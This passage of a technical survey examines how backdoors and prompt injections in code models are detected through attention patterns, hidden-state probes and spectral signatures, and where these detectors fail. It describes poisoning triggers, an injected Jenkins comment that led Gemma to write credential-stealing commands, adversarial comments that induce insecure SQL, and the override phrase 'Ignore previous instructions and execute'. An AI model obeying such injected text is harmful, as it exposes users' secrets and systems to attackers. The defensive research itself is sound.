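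Both studies plotted the weights that produce queries, keys and values, along with CodeBERT's bias terms, and found negligible differences between clean and poisoned models. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved these parameters from the pre-trained model. In the last layer, the poisoned CodeBERT had moved slightly further than the clean one, but the poisoned CodeT5 had moved less than its clean version, so the size of the change can't be used to identify the poisoned model.

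These plots are a blunt instrument. They show how often each value occurs in a matrix but not where. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

contain the same values, but the first leaves a vector unchanged and the second swaps its two entries. Each of CodeBERT's query, key and value matrices has 768 rows and 768 columns, or almost 590,000 values, so a backdoor could easily change what a matrix does without visibly changing the plot. The backdoor must be somewhere in the model's parameters, because they are all that differs between the two copies.

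Hussain and colleagues took one hidden-state vector per program from each layer of the poisoned CodeBERT and sorted the vectors into 50 groups by similarity. In the first six layers, programs with triggers were spread across all the groups. In the last six, a large share of them fell into a single group. The clean model showed no such pattern.

Both studies also examined the vectors that summarise whole programs, using only vulnerable test functions, with and without triggers. They plotted these vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar vectors close together. In the clean models, the functions with triggers were scattered among the rest, but in the poisoned models they formed about as many clusters as there were triggers.

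Some separation was inevitable because the model bases its answer on this vector. The backdoor changes the answer for nearly every function with a trigger, so those functions need different vectors from the ones the model still classifies as vulnerable. But this does not explain why each trigger has its own cluster, since all the triggers presumably lead to the same wrong answer. The vectors seem to reflect which trigger was present as well as the answer it caused. It would also be useful to check where the vectors fall for vulnerable functions that the model classifies as safe without a trigger.

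### Fixed matrices and changing attention patterns

Hussain and colleagues use "attention weights" to mean the learned matrices, not the normalized attention scores between tokens. The difference matters for interpreting their negative result.

The matrices stay fixed after training, but the vectors they multiply change with every program, and so does the resulting attention pattern. In the earlier example, `offset` gave 67% of its attention to `buffer`. If a trigger with the key $(3, 0, 2, 2)$ replaces `buffer`, the key's dot product with the query of `offset` is 10, and the trigger receives 98% of the attention. A model can therefore have unremarkable matrices and still produce very unusual attention when a trigger appears. Neither 2024 study measured these attention patterns.

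*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) measured how triggers change attention in models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The researchers looked for attention heads in which most tokens give their largest weight to the same token, then checked whether inserting the trigger moved that focus to the trigger. For film reviews, 86% of backdoored models had at least one head whose focus moved from a separator, such as a full stop, to the trigger, compared with 1% of clean models. Most of the affected heads were in the last few layers.

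Lyu and colleagues also tested whether these heads cause the error, which Sun and colleagues did not do for adversarial examples. Disabling all the affected heads raised accuracy on reviews with triggers by 22 to 32 percentage points across four datasets. The triggers had originally caused misclassification at least 97% of the time, so about two thirds or more of these reviews were still misclassified. The affected heads cause only part of the backdoor's effect, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

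Their detector needs neither the trigger nor the poisoned data. It inserts candidate words into clean reviews, keeps the words that change most of the model's answers, and flags the model if one of those words also draws the attention of some heads. It distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with 94% to 97% accuracy. However, the candidates were 5,486 neutral words that apparently came from the same lexicon as the triggers. A variable name can be almost any string, so a defender of a code model couldn't test every possible name.

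Triggers also change attention in larger models that generate text. According to *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025), some attention heads become almost identical when a trigger is present. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a "double triangle" pattern, in which the model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Microsoft used this pattern in a scanner for models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

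### Finding poisoned examples with spectral signatures

The clusters in the 2024 studies came from researchers who knew the triggers and could add them to test programs. A defender doesn't know the trigger, but may have the training data, where the poisoned examples already contain it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a way to find such examples in image data:

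1. Train a model on the untrusted data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record a hidden-state vector $R(x_i)$ for each.
3. Subtract the average vector $\hat{R}$ from each of them.
4. Find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction, $s_i = ((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v)^2$.
6. Do the same for every other label, remove the highest-scoring examples, and train a new model on what remains.

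The defender has to assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and removes 1.5 times that many.

Suppose five functions are labelled safe, and each has a hidden state of two numbers. Function E is vulnerable, but the attacker has added a trigger to it and falsely labelled it safe.

| Function | Hidden state | After subtracting the average (3, 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
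| B | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| C | (3, 5) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| D | (3, 1) | (0, −2) | 0 |
| E | (7, 3) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The squared values add up to 24 in the first position and 10 in the second, and the two positions are uncorrelated, so the main direction is $(1, 0)$. E has by far the highest score. If the defender assumes one poisoned function and rounds 1.5 up to two, the defender removes E and either A or B.

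The method fails when clean examples vary more than the attack does. If the second number changes to 6 for A and C and to 0 for B and D, the average is still (3, 3), but the main direction becomes $(0, 1)$. Each clean function then scores 9, and E scores 0. One remedy is to use several directions and add up the squared distances. With both directions, E scores 16 again, and no clean function scores more than 13.

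Tran and colleagues prove that one direction is enough if the clean and poisoned averages are far enough apart. If $\epsilon$ is the share of poisoned examples and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\epsilon}$$

For $\sigma = 1$, the averages must be about 11 apart at 5% poisoning and about 24 apart at 1%. Rare poison is harder to find because it contributes less to the overall variation.

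In image experiments, the method often removed every poisoned example, but it did not work when applied to raw pixels. Training probably explains the difference, because a model that amplifies the trigger in its hidden states can fit the false labels more easily.

An attacker can make the separation between poisoned and clean inputs smaller. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images whose hidden states resembled those of clean images. The test set had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the defence flagged 135. In most tests it caught none of the poisoned images, while picking 135 at random would have caught about 17.

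### Tuning the method for code

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted spectral signatures to models that predict the name of a method from its code. Neither token counts nor token embeddings separated poisoned examples from clean ones. The encoder's output worked for one type of model, but another needed vectors from its attention mechanism. They found that one direction was not enough for code, and later researchers usually used ten.

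Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether that choice was good. The task was to summarise Python functions, and every poisoned example had the same false summary, claiming that the function loads safely from disk. They tried 28 settings, varying the number of directions, the share of data removed, and whether CodeBERT or CodeT5 supplied the hidden states.

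The attacks used three kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger is always the same, a grammatical one is generated at random from a set of rules, and an adaptive one depends on the program it is inserted into. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. The table shows the success rate after the defender removes the flagged examples and retrains the model.

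| Trigger | Poisoned share | Usual setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

Le and colleagues call the usual setting suboptimal in six of the nine cases and report an average improvement of 41.67 points. The attack success rate is lower in only five of them, by an average of 50 points. In the sixth, both settings reduce it to zero.

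A defender is unlikely to see gains this large, because the researchers chose the best setting for each attack after measuring how well every setting worked against it. That measurement requires knowing the trigger. The comparison may also favour the new settings because they remove more data. At 5% poisoning, the usual setting as described removes 7.5% of the examples, while the new ones remove 10% or 15%.

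The clearest result is at 1% poisoning, where attacks still succeeded 97.80% of the time on average when the defence used one to three directions, but only 10.80% when it used ten or more. This fits the theory, because the direction of a rare trigger may rank well below the main directions of ordinary variation. Le and colleagues also recommend few directions for heavier poisoning, but the evidence for this is weak. At 5%, attacks succeeded on average 75.86% of the time with few directions and 82.23% with many, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

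The method was tested on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with 1% of the data poisoned. Using 50 directions instead of 10 halved the success rates of the adaptive trigger (from 25% to 12.5%) and the grammatical trigger (from 100% to 50%). The fixed trigger still succeeded every time. These percentages could come from as few as eight test programs, so the improvement is uncertain.

The study also shows why removing a large share of the poisoned examples may not be enough. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, removing 90% of 1,000 poisoned examples leaves 100, while removing half of 100 leaves only 50. Le and colleagues found that the share of clean examples in the remaining data predicted the success of the defence much better than the share of poison removed (rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.31). A defender can't calculate either figure without knowing which examples are poisoned, so this finding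 helps researchers who planted the poison themselves.

### Could the method find adversarial inputs in use?

Spectral signatures suit someone who trains a model on data from an untrusted source. The method requires the training set, access to the hidden states, an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, and enough computing power to train the model twice. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training set to search, so they need a method like those from Lyu and colleagues or Microsoft.

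A defender could look for adversarial examples by applying the same scoring to a log of incoming programs, grouped by the label the model gave them. This would not require the original programs. But poisoned examples share a trigger that the model has learned to amplify, whereas ALERT chooses different names for different programs. An unpoisoned model has learned no common response to those names, so the hidden states of the adversarial programs may not move in a common direction.

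If they do, it is probably the direction from the right answer to the wrong one, and natural errors may lie along it too. A high score for a function that CodeBERT labels safe could then mean that the function resembles vulnerable code, whether or not anyone has edited it.

Attacks may also be too rare for the method to detect. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial and $\sigma = 1$, the theorem guarantees detection only when the two averages are about 77 apart. The method might work better if an attacker reused one name that fools the model on many programs, since that name would act much like a trigger.

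None of these backdoor studies tested the method on adversarial examples. A simple test would mix ALERT's adversarial examples into CodeBERT's ordinary test functions at rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and score the functions within each predicted label. The method would be useful for detecting attacks only if the adversarial examples scored higher than ordinary functions that CodeBERT misclassifies.

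## Internal signals in large language models that read and write code

In most experiments so far, a model picks one label from a short list, and an attack succeeds if the label changes. A large language model that works on code produces text instead. It explains a file, writes a function or, as part of an agent, issues commands that other software runs. Sun and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

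Large language models also usually face a different attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker puts an instruction into text the model will read, hoping the model will follow it instead of the user's request. The injection is indirect if it arrives in a file, web page or email that the model processes for someone else. The attack succeeds only if the model acts on the instruction.

### Instructions hidden in code

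In one example from *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) asked Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, to analyse a configuration file for Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically. A comment in the file contained a request for an extra step that would collect passwords and keys from the machine and upload them to a server, and Gemma wrote the commands for it.

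Like renaming a variable, adding this comment doesn't change how the file behaves, because Jenkins ignores comments. But a new variable name can look ordinary, whereas anyone who reads the comment can see the instruction in it.

A comment can also lead a model to write insecure code. In *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) ran 2,800 trials with four models, including GPT-4. Some prompts contained comments such as "Use string concatenation for SQL queries", an unsafe way to build database queries. On average, the models wrote vulnerable code in 3.5% of trials with neutral prompts and 37.4% of trials with adversarial ones.

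The four kinds of input have close counterparts here:

| With a small classifier | With a large language model |
|---|---|
| Original | A file with no injected instruction |
| Adversarial example | An injection that the model acts on |
| Failed mutation | An injection that the model ignores or refuses |
| Natural error | Wrong or insecure output with no attacker involved |

Reading a model's attention and hidden states requires access to its weights. A company that runs Gemma on its own machines has this access, but a GPT-4 customer receives only the output.

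### How Attention Tracker works

Someone defending CodeBERT against adversarial inputs usually doesn't have the original version of a program to compare it with. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing two parts of the same input. An application normally builds its prompt from a trusted instruction and untrusted data, so it knows which tokens belong to each part.

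Their detector looks at the last token of the prompt, which has the most direct influence on the start of the response. If $A(\text{instruction})$ and $A(\text{data})$ are the total attention that this token gives to each part within one head, the head's focus is

$$\text{focus} = \frac{A(\text{instruction})}{A(\text{instruction}) + A(\text{data})}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the instruction, 0.1 to the data and the rest to formatting tokens. Its focus is 0.75. If an injection reverses the first two numbers, the focus drops to 0.25. Hung and colleagues call this shift the distraction effect. (Their paper defines the score as attention to the instruction alone, but Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the released code uses the ratio.)

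Only some heads react this way. To find them, Hung and colleagues gave each model 30 ordinary sentences, with and without an added command to ignore the previous instruction. They kept a head if

$$\mu_{\text{normal}} - 4\sigma_{\text{normal}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the head's scores and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. A head that averages 0.7 on normal prompts and 0.3 on attacks passes if both standard deviations are 0.04, because 0.54 is greater than 0.46. With standard deviations of 0.06 it fails.

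In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, three of the 1,024 heads passed. Averaging the scores of these three heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on deepset, a set of short prompts, compared with 0.821 for all heads. Across five models and two benchmarks, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00.

Hung and colleagues also found that attack types with higher success rates draw more attention away from the instruction. This doesn't establish that attention can separate a successful injection from a failed one of the same type.

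### Five signals on successful and failed injections

Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, measured how well Attention Tracker and four other detectors pick up successful and failed injections.

| Signal | What it measures | What the researchers used to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Final-token probe (PIShield) | Whether the last token's hidden state resembles those of injected prompts | Clean and injected prompts |
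| Attention diversion (Attention Tracker) | How far attention has moved to the untrusted text | Sentences with and without a simple injection |
| Role projection (Role Confusion) | Whether the model represents the untrusted text like a system message, which has high authority | The same web texts presented in different roles |
| Exposure probe | Whether the hidden state just before the response indicates a recent injection | Agent sessions with and without injections |
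| Concept readout (J-Lens) | Whether hidden states point to words such as "injection" or "fraud" | Clean and injected prompts |

J-Lens is short for Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in the hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ changes the final hidden state, on average over many prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Multiplying a middle layer's hidden state by $J_\ell$ converts it to the last layer's representation, from which the model normally chooses its next word. The result is a list of words that the state makes more likely. Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on how prominently attack-related words appeared in these lists. Their method also uses the first 20 tokens of the response, so unlike the other four, it can't stop a response before it begins.

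Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it were tested on 2,000 injections each, along with 1,000 harmless prompts. Every prompt stated a task and then gave the external content under a separate heading. Another language model judged each response twice, with a further check of doubtful cases. An injection counted as successful only if the response carried it out, not if the response only quoted it or warned about it. 800 injections succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma.

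The table gives the AUROC for each group of injections against the same harmless prompts.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

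Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and Role Confusion detect successful injections better than failed ones on both models. PIShield and J-Lens do the opposite. On Qwen, PIShield scores a failed injection higher than a harmless prompt 90% of the time, but a successful injection only 64% of the time. A defender who chose PIShield for its good overall results on injected prompts could therefore miss many of the attacks that do harm.

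Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy to recognise and therefore easy for the model to refuse. A subtler one may leave a weaker trace of recognition but influence the response more.

Sun and colleagues made the same comparison in a different setting, between adversarial examples and failed mutations. In both cases, attention changes more when the attack succeeds. But Gupta and Tembey compare successful and failed injections separately with harmless prompts, not with each other, so the table doesn't show how well any signal separates successes from failures. If every harmless prompt scored 0, every failed injection 0.5 and every successful one 1, both AUROCs would be 1, and the table wouldn't show that the signal separates failed from successful injections perfectly.

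### Could something other than success explain the gap?

Sun and colleagues compared nearly identical programs, but the successful and failed injections in Gupta and Tembey's collection are different texts. One difference comes from how they built the collection. To obtain more successes, they took failed injections, added a sentence presenting the instruction as authoritative, and kept the versions that worked. The Jenkins comment is one of these. Such versions make up 53 of the 800 successes against Qwen and 234 of the 569 against Gemma, but none of the failures, so a detector might react to the added sentence rather than to what makes an injection succeed.

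An AUROC is an average over attacks, so this problem can change it only by a limited amount. Even if every altered injection scored higher than all the harmless prompts, Attention Tracker's AUROC on the remaining successes would be 0.945 for Qwen and 0.808 for Gemma, well above its AUROCs for failures. Role Confusion's small advantage on Gemma might not hold. In the same worst case, its AUROC on the remaining successes would be 0.664, below the 0.757 for failures.

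The two groups may also differ in length, wording or subject. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge this and cite Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), who found that length, position or surface appearance could explain a probe's apparently excellent results. Attention Tracker could be sensitive to length because a longer document has more tokens to attend to. Testing a classifier that uses only the length of the external content would show how well length alone separates the two groups.

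Gupta and Tembey's explanation for why the detectors fall into two groups is also incomplete. They argue that the grouping depends on what each detector measures and what it was trained to detect. But PIShield and the exposure probe fall into opposite groups, even though both are linear probes that read a hidden state near the end of the prompt and both were trained on labels for whether an injection was present. The difference could come from their training examples, since the exposure probe was trained on agent sessions and PIShield on single prompts.

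### Predicting whether the model will obey

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained one probe to detect injections and another to predict whether the model would follow them. Both use the same ratio as Attention Tracker but can give each head its own weight. According to Gupta and Tembey, the first probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000. Among attacks alone, it separated successful from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.707, and the second probe reached 0.953.

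This is stronger evidence than the five-signal table because it compares successes directly with failures. The attention ratios contain a good deal of information about success, but a detector trained only to find injections uses it poorly.

BASIS rejects a prompt only if it predicts both that an injection is present and that the model will obey it. A user may still need a summary of a document that contains an injection, and the model can safely provide one if it ignores the injection. However, if BASIS wrongly predicts that the model will ignore an injection, the attack gets through even though the first probe detected it.

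Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed the exposure probe in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They tested it on eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, using attacks, tasks and system instructions that were absent from its training data. The AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same test results.

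The best layer varied widely. It was layer 2 of 32 in one Qwen model, layer 18 of 64 in a larger one and layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. A defender would have to search for the right layer in each new model.

A model can obey an injection even when its internal signals clearly show that one is present. Gupta and Tembey cite Dong and colleagues' analysis of 634 agent turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47.0% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action.

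When the probe's score is high, Dong and colleagues insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning instead of rejecting the prompt. On difficult tasks, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B. A false alarm does less harm with a warning than with a rejection, because the model can still finish the user's task.

The probe can also be used, with limits, for agents whose weights are closed. Dong and colleagues fed transcripts from other models into Qwen3-8B and found that its probe worked about as well on them as each model's own probe. A small open model can therefore be used to check what a closed agent has read. It probably reveals less about whether the agent will obey what it has read, since that depends partly on the agent's own hidden states.

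### Long inputs weaken Attention Tracker

Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks such as banking. The injections in AgentDojo sit inside the long, structured results that tools return to the agent. With heads chosen on simple sentences, as in the original method, Attention Tracker's average AUROC was 0.57 on AgentDojo, close to chance, compared with 0.97 on deepset.

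Attention Tracker assumes that attention to the instruction falls during an attack, and it discards heads where attention rises. Kawasaki and Lee found such a rise in 41.7% of heads on AgentDojo in Qwen2-1.5B, the one model they examined in detail. Their alternative, AttnDA, gives each head a positive or negative weight according to how its attention changes. With training examples from AgentDojo, AttnDA reached an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.62 for Attention Tracker. When they trained AttnDA on the other benchmarks, its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.65.

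The comparison uses 51 AgentDojo samples, so the exact figures are uncertain. Kawasaki and Lee also did not separate successful injections from failed ones. Attention Tracker did much worse on failed injections in Gupta and Tembey's experiment, so a large share of them could partly explain the poor result. The tests did not include agents that execute code.

Reading attention from long inputs also takes a lot of memory. Efficient software normally computes attention without storing the full table of weights. Storing it raised memory use from 1.7 to 9.6 GB for 2,048 tokens. The tables grow with the square of the input length, so at 8,192 tokens the extra 7.9 GB would become roughly 126 GB. A program could instead store only the last token's row, which is all that Attention Tracker and AttnDA need.

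### The shape of attention under code injection

In *The Shape of Vulnerability*, Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) studied the overall pattern of attention among tokens. They used persistent homology, a method for describing the shape of a set of points at many scales.

The method treats each token as a point and places two tokens close together if they attend strongly to each other. It then links every pair of tokens closer than a cut-off distance, which it raises from zero. Sometimes the links form a ring around a hole. As the cut-off rises, new links cross the hole and fill it. The method records the cut-offs at which each hole appears and disappears. It treats holes that last over a wide range of cut-offs as structure and short-lived ones as noise.

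Suppose four tokens form a ring in which neighbours are 0.3 apart and opposite tokens are 0.5 apart. The hole appears at a distance of 0.3 and disappears at 0.5, so it lasts for 0.2. If an added instruction brings the opposite tokens to 0.35 apart, the hole lasts for only 0.05.

Tsai and colleagues added prefixes such as "Ignore previous instructions and execute" to descriptions of Python exercises. They compared 20 pairs of prompts in several small models, including CodeBERT. The prefixes generally made the holes less varied. To measure the change, they matched the holes in each pair of prompts as closely as possible and recorded the largest remaining mismatch. This mismatch averaged 0.0092 for CodeBERT, 0.0061 for RoBERTa and 0.0048 for BERT.

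The experiment can't show whether code models are particularly vulnerable to injected code, as the paper suggests they may be. CodeBERT is an encoder and doesn't carry out instructions, so the size of the change in its attention doesn't indicate whether an attack would succeed. Adding any prefix also lengthens the prompt and redistributes attention. A comparison with harmless prefixes of the same length would show how much of the change is due to the injected instruction, but the description of the data doesn't mention any.

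Tsai and colleagues are also inconsistent about CodeBERT, describing the points for its injected prompts as tightly clustered in one passage and as "spanning nearly the entire birth-death space" in another. They did not test a detector, so the practical value of the method is unknown.

### Security information that the model's answer leaves out

Hidden states can also help detect unintentional errors, such as accidentally insecure code. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about vulnerabilities that its answers omit. Wiryadi proposes using an open-weight model to review code written by a closed one.

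For each of five open-weight models, Wiryadi trained a linear probe on pairs of Python functions, one vulnerable and one fixed. The training pairs covered four types of weakness. The main test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each of which programmers had fixed by changing a single function. The probe was right if it scored the vulnerable version higher than the fixed one.

When Wiryadi asked the same models for a written verdict, they gave the same answer for both versions in 72% to 97% of pairs. A yes-or-no answer hides small differences, so Wiryadi also compared the probabilities the models gave to "yes". The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each method ranked the vulnerable version higher.

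| Model | Probe | Reasoning before the answer | Prompt with examples | Prompt without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-Small | 66.9 | 53.1 | 45.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2 | 55.5 | 56.5 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4 | 56.2 | 49.3 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2 | 57.8 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8 | 44.7 | 35.4 | 33.6 |

The probe scores highest for every model, but its lead over reasoning before the answer is statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. For most models, it still ranks more than a third of the pairs wrongly, compared with half for guessing.

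The test is also easier than a real review, in which the reviewer has one version of a function and no fix to compare it with. Wiryadi did not set a cut-off for judging unfamiliar functions on their own. In Ribeiro and colleagues' work on code correctness, a signal that separated near-identical programs did not carry over to ordinary ones, and Wiryadi's probe may also fail to carry over. In preliminary runs, the probe also did no better than chance on weaknesses found mainly in C and C++.

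Wiryadi did not test whether renaming variables would mislead the probe, but does cite evidence that small edits can change large models' written verdicts. Ullah and colleagues (2024) found that trivial changes, such as renaming a variable or adding an unrelated library call, reversed 17% to 26% of verdicts from GPT-4 and PaLM2.

### A filter that reads only prompts and code

Del Orbe and colleagues built a filter that needs no access to the model's internal values. Before the model responds, the filter searches the prompt for suspicious phrases, such as "must use" or "for now", especially in the text just before the function the model will write. It also looks for unusual text and suggestions that contradict security requirements. After the model responds, the filter checks the generated code for known weaknesses and compares it with code generated from a clean prompt.

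On 560 held-out cases, the filter detected 89.1% of positives with a false positive rate of 0.3%. The prompt checks alone detected 73.3%, and the code checks alone detected 67.8%. The combined rate is close to the 91.4% expected if the two sets of checks missed cases independently, so the two sets seem to catch substantially different cases.

These figures look better than most results for internal signals, but Del Orbe and colleagues do not say whether a positive is an adversarial prompt or a response that contains vulnerable code. A quarter of their trials used neutral prompts, so a representative set of 560 would contain 140 of them. One false alarm among 140 is already 0.7%, which suggests that a positive is not just an adversarial prompt. If it means vulnerable code, natural errors also count as positives, and the filter is partly a vulnerability detector.

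The 0.3% false positive rate also rests on very little data. With 560 cases in total, it must mean one false alarm among roughly 290 to 400 negatives, so the true rate could easily exceed 1%. The reported precision of 99.7% is inconsistent with these figures. That many negatives leave at most about 270 positives, and detecting 89.1% of them with one false alarm gives a precision of no more than 99.6%.

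Even if the figures were clearly defined, they would measure different things. The filter's two rates apply to one fixed cut-off, whereas an AUROC summarises performance across all cut-offs, and Wiryadi's percentages compare two versions of a function. The filter also inspects finished code, while Attention Tracker produces its score before the model writes anything. Del Orbe and colleagues tested the filter on the same kinds of phrases it searches for, so an attacker who knows those phrases could try different wording.

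A fair comparison would run the filter and the internal detectors on the same files and the same open-weight model, at the same false positive rate. The files should include legitimate comments with instructions for programmers, since these are common in real code and could trigger either method.
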